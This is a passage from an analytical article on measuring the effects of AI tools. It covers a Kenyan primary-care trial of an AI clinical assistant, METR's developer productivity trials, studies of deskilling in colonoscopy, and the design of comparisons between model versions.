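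### How the adjusted result reversed the raw one

Summaries of the trial could give opposite impressions. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw failure rates, 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. Both are correct, because the 23% decrease reflects the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, while the raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly against the tool.

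The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. It matters because the proportion of patients from each clinic differed between the two groups. At Pipeline, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at Zimmerman the numbers were 401 and 1,088. The table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure rates, chosen so that AI Consult lowers failures by a fifth at both clinics.

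| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1.0% of 585 | 0.8% of 90 |
| Zimmerman | 4.0% of 401 | 3.2% of 1,088 |
| Both together | 2.2% of 986 | 3.0% of 1,178 |

This is Simpson's paradox again, because most patients whose clinicians had the tool attended the clinic where failures are more common. The 2025 study had randomized clinicians within each clinic, which makes such an imbalance less likely, but the trial randomized them in blocks, apparently without balancing the groups at each clinic.

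Individual clinicians may have contributed too. There were 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each, so a few busy clinicians with difficult patients could noticeably change the raw totals.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves caution. When failures are so rare, this kind of model only partly corrects for differences between clinics. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but these are not independent results because the analysis pulled each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. Researchers also failed to reach 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, a difference that could matter if the missing patients were unusually ill.

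### Randomizing clinicians and leakage between colleagues

Both studies used cluster randomization, with each clinician and all of their patients as one cluster. If the researchers had randomized patients, the same clinician would have had the tool for one patient and not for the next, and could have applied its advice to both. The fall in visits that started red suggests this carryover would have been a serious problem.

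Clustering makes the results less precise by an amount that depends on the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, that corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006, yet it makes 9,347 patients as informative as about 6,200 independent ones.

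Randomizing by clinician does not prevent leakage, a form of interference in which the comparison group gets some benefit from the tool. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. In a survey during the 2025 study, one clinician said the tool had influenced the notes of colleagues without access. Some clinicians in the trial's comparison group got access by mistake, which affected 45 visits. The researchers excluded from the analysis the 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups.

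As in the support center, leakage would make a helpful tool look less effective than it is. In the 2025 study, the steady rate of red alerts in shadow mode suggests that leakage was limited, at least for the problems the tool flags.

Earlier experience could have had a similar effect. Clinicians could use version 1 in 2024, and the trial began only days after the 2025 study ended. Any clinicians who moved from the AI group of that study to the comparison group of the trial would still have had habits from the study.

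Assigning whole clinics would stop leakage between colleagues, but with only 16 clinics the trial would lose much of its statistical power. If patients at the same clinic resembled each other as much as was assumed in the trial for patients of the same clinician, the design effect would rise to about 4.3. The 9,347 patients would then provide only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. This design would be more practical for a chain with hundreds of clinics.

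### From a better note to better care

The physicians who rated the notes did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, but the tool had influenced the notes. In the trial, clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Suppose two clinicians each listen to a child's chest, but only the first records it, prompted by an alert. The children receive the same examination, but the second clinician gets a lower rating. Blinding cannot correct this, because the ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down.

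This may be why history-taking showed the largest gain in 2025. It probably does not explain everything, since raters also found fewer wrong medications. In the trial, adjusted spending per patient on antibiotics was $0.15 lower with AI Consult, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient. Better records alone would not lower antibiotic spending, because it depends on what clinicians prescribed.

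Other checks on specific actions were less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the comparison group received appropriate treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever comparison covered only 315 patients. Still, if the better ratings reflected much better care, we would expect these results to show some improvement.

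In the review of 1,000 red alerts, experts considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. A more accurate model would not by itself get clinicians to follow its advice, and the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

Even perfect compliance might do little for the average patient within two weeks. In 2025, raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Some errors, such as missed high blood pressure, may take years to cause harm.

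Patients' reactions are also an imperfect measure. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may want an antibiotic they don't need and go elsewhere if they don't get it. A tool that reduces unnecessary prescriptions could then appear to make outcomes worse.

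Agweyu and colleagues argue that improvements in records deserve attention despite the trial's main result. Hospitalizations and deaths are too rare to measure in most trials, and results for any single disease don't capture the value of a tool that advises on all of them. They suggest that better diagnoses and treatment plans may eventually lead to better health. The earlier safety review offers some support for this, since reviewers had safety concerns about 14% of the high-quality notes written before AI advice and 63% of the totally inadequate ones.

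The link between record quality and safety is weaker than it looks, because the same reviewers judged both from the same notes, and clinicians wrote those notes before seeing the tool's advice. A clinician who writes a thorough note unaided has probably examined the patient thoroughly, but a note that becomes thorough after an alert may be weaker evidence of a thorough examination. Record quality is a reasonable early measure if researchers combine it with evidence that depends less on how clinicians write, such as prescriptions, completed tests and referrals. They could also send trained actors with scripted symptoms to both groups of clinicians and record what each clinician does.

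### Evaluating the next version

Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark", tied to a particular model version and set of data. The version is slightly uncertain because the paper names a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrollment began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

The trial compared AI Consult with no AI, and the difference between two versions would probably be smaller. Suppose version 2 has a failure rate of 1.5% and version 3 lowers it to 1.3%. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 160,000 patients under the same assumptions. Enrolling them at the trial's rate would take nearly four years, and Penda would probably have replaced version 3 by then.

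Penda could test the advice itself faster in shadow mode, by showing clinicians version 2's advice while version 3 reads the same notes. Physicians would then rate both sets of advice without knowing which version wrote them. The comparison should use only the first response in each visit, because clinicians may revise their notes after seeing version 2's alert, leaving version 3 with fewer problems to find. This would measure the fixed-input effect. Penda would still have to assign clinicians randomly to the two versions, preferably within each clinic and with the same coaching, and compare their prescriptions and test orders to learn whether they act on the better advice.

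## Developer productivity trials: losing the comparison group

The Kenyan studies compared clinicians who had AI Consult with colleagues who worked without it. This kind of comparison gets harder once people rely on a tool. Many software developers now refuse to work without AI, and those who agree to may have become worse at working without it. Either change shifts the baseline for measuring a new version.

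### Two trials by METR

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran its first trial from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mainly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

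The outcome was the percentage change in working time,

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the developers took 19% longer with AI (S = +19%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Developers had to list each task before the coin flip because AI can change what people count as a task. If METR had counted finished pieces of code instead, a developer who used AI to split the same work into smaller pieces would have looked more productive. But the list is only useful if it includes all the kinds of work developers usually do.

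METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It covered more than 800 tasks by ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table combines METR's February 2026 estimates with the earlier result.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
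| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates favor AI, but both intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% is a before-and-after difference, because the coin flips balanced the tasks only within each trial. Better tools may not explain it, since the tasks and the pay had also changed and the developers had probably become better at using AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis of the first trial, suggests that even with no progress in AI, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more if the effect varied between trials as much as it does in medicine and economics.

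### Tasks that never reach the coin flip

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, but the two changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate.

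Withheld tasks can hide an improvement. In an invented example, a developer has eight small tasks and two large ones. The old tool saves 10% of the time on every task. The new tool is no better on small tasks but saves 90% on large ones.

| | Without AI | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small tasks | 16 hours | 14.4 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Two large tasks | 20 hours | 18 hours | 2 hours |
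| All ten | 36 hours | 32.4 hours | 16.4 hours |

In a trial of the old tool, the developer submits all ten tasks, and the researchers find a saving of 10%. In a trial of the new tool, the developer holds back the large tasks to avoid spending 20 hours doing them by hand. The researchers again find a saving of 10%, although the new tool would save 54% on all ten.

Random assignment makes the tasks in the two groups alike on average, but only the tasks that developers submit. If w is the share of unaided working time that the withheld tasks would take, the effect on all tasks is

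(1 − w) × (effect on submitted tasks) + w × (effect on withheld tasks).

The trial estimates only the effect on submitted tasks. Adding more developers would make the 10% estimate more precise but no closer to 54%. Weighting, which helped with the readmission alerts, fails here because the large tasks have no chance of entering the trial. The bias also tends to grow as tools improve, because better tools give developers more reason to hold tasks back.

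Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short. Agents also made time hard to record. If a developer works on something else while an agent runs for an hour, then spends ten minutes checking its output, they could reasonably report either ten minutes or seventy.

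METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the time AI saves. That is reasonable given the missing tasks and developers, but errors in recording time could bias the estimates in either direction.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this selection in METR's released data. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the observed range, which gave a saving of about 20%.

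The gap between 12% and 5% fits METR's explanation, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that it widened the gap, and did not estimate the uncertainty. TFD presents the 20% as an illustration, and the figure depends on what the missing tasks are like. If many of those tasks would shrink from 20 hours to two, 20% is far too low.

### Estimates without an AI-free group

METR has since tried measures that do not require anyone to give up AI. In a May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The respondents might well be wrong, since the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

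Company records don't depend on people's impressions, but they can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, a conclusion that others at METR dispute. This is a before-and-after comparison that assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

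Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, had a comparison group because the 718 firms they studied adopted AI at different times. Coding agents increased the number of lines written by 30%, but finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and led to more revisions. These results may not apply to Anthropic, but they are a good reason not to treat extra code as extra output. Like the customer-support study, this one depends on parallel trends.

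### When unaided skill changes

The baseline can also move because people get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of procedures that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies, switching it on for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared procedures done without AI in about the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

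| | Procedures | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that used only the later period would show a gain of about 3 points from the tool, yet doctors using it found adenomas about 3 points less often than they had before it was introduced. Either 3-point difference could be due to chance. If the fall in unaided detection is real, the comparison within the later period estimates what would happen if a doctor switched the tool off today, while the comparison with the earlier period is closer to the total effect of introducing it.

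Several other things could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas much less often in patients under 60. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by splitting patients into two groups at age 60. The two centers with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

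In her commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Data from Polish centers that faced the same suspension but had no AI would help separate the suspension's effects from the tool's.

The fall might also have happened because doctors searched less closely for growths and put more effort into other parts of the examination, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter with the same title as the study. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

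*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of a different AI tool. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The interval around that change includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The phases came in a fixed order, and the trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

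Neither METR trial measured whether developers had become worse at working without AI. If they had, their work without AI would take longer, and an unchanged tool would seem to save more time each year. Withheld tasks have the opposite effect, making the tool seem to save less time, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

A company choosing between two versions can randomly assign people to the old or new one, without a group working without AI. Few people will refuse this assignment while the old version is still useful. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to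 match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

METR set the task, so nobody could withhold it. But one task cannot represent a developer's work, and the result does not measure the speedup over working without AI. People are 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, so they would be 1.8 times as fast as without AI if Opus 4.6 saves no time on this task, and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 already doubles their speed.

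*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving a fixed set of tasks to engineers using each new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model for 50 one-hour tasks. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time, because anyone who had seen a task before would be faster. Engineers may also get better at using AI between rounds, so each round should include an old model as well as the new one. This requires the model's developer to keep old versions available.

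Even then, people would bring habits from newer models to the old one. A lasting holdout group, like the one proposed for Scotland, would preserve the old habits too, but its members would have to keep using the worse tool. As the gap between versions grows, people may refuse to use the old version, just as they now refuse to work without AI.

### Paying for representative tasks

Researchers who still want a comparison group without AI could draw tasks at random from everything a developer plans to do, and pay enough that few developers refuse. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. The cost rises as AI improves, because the tasks where AI helps most take the longest by hand. At $150 an hour, a 20-hour task costs $3,000 without AI, or $300 if AI cuts it to two hours. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would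 then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse and the estimates to be less precise.

Researchers also have to decide which tasks to represent, since AI changes what people choose to do. METR's May 2026 note on task substitution gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code. If AI halves the time coding takes, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. If the engineer uses the spare time to write four more pieces of code, the day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, including that people divide their time well, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the gains in METR's example are 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

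### Randomizing before people depend on AI

Researchers can also start a trial before most people have adopted the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. After six months, those given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers take a long time to write, so six months may be too short to detect a difference.

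The control group could still use AI, and 25% of them did for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those given access. Access can therefore have a small effect even when using AI has a large one. If free access led 9% of the group to take up AI, and AI doubled those people's output, the group's average output would rise by only about 9%.

The trial also provides little evidence about the people most eager to use agents, who had already adopted them and so could not be included in the randomized comparison. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. A similar trial run later would have fewer people to recruit, and they would probably be even less typical.
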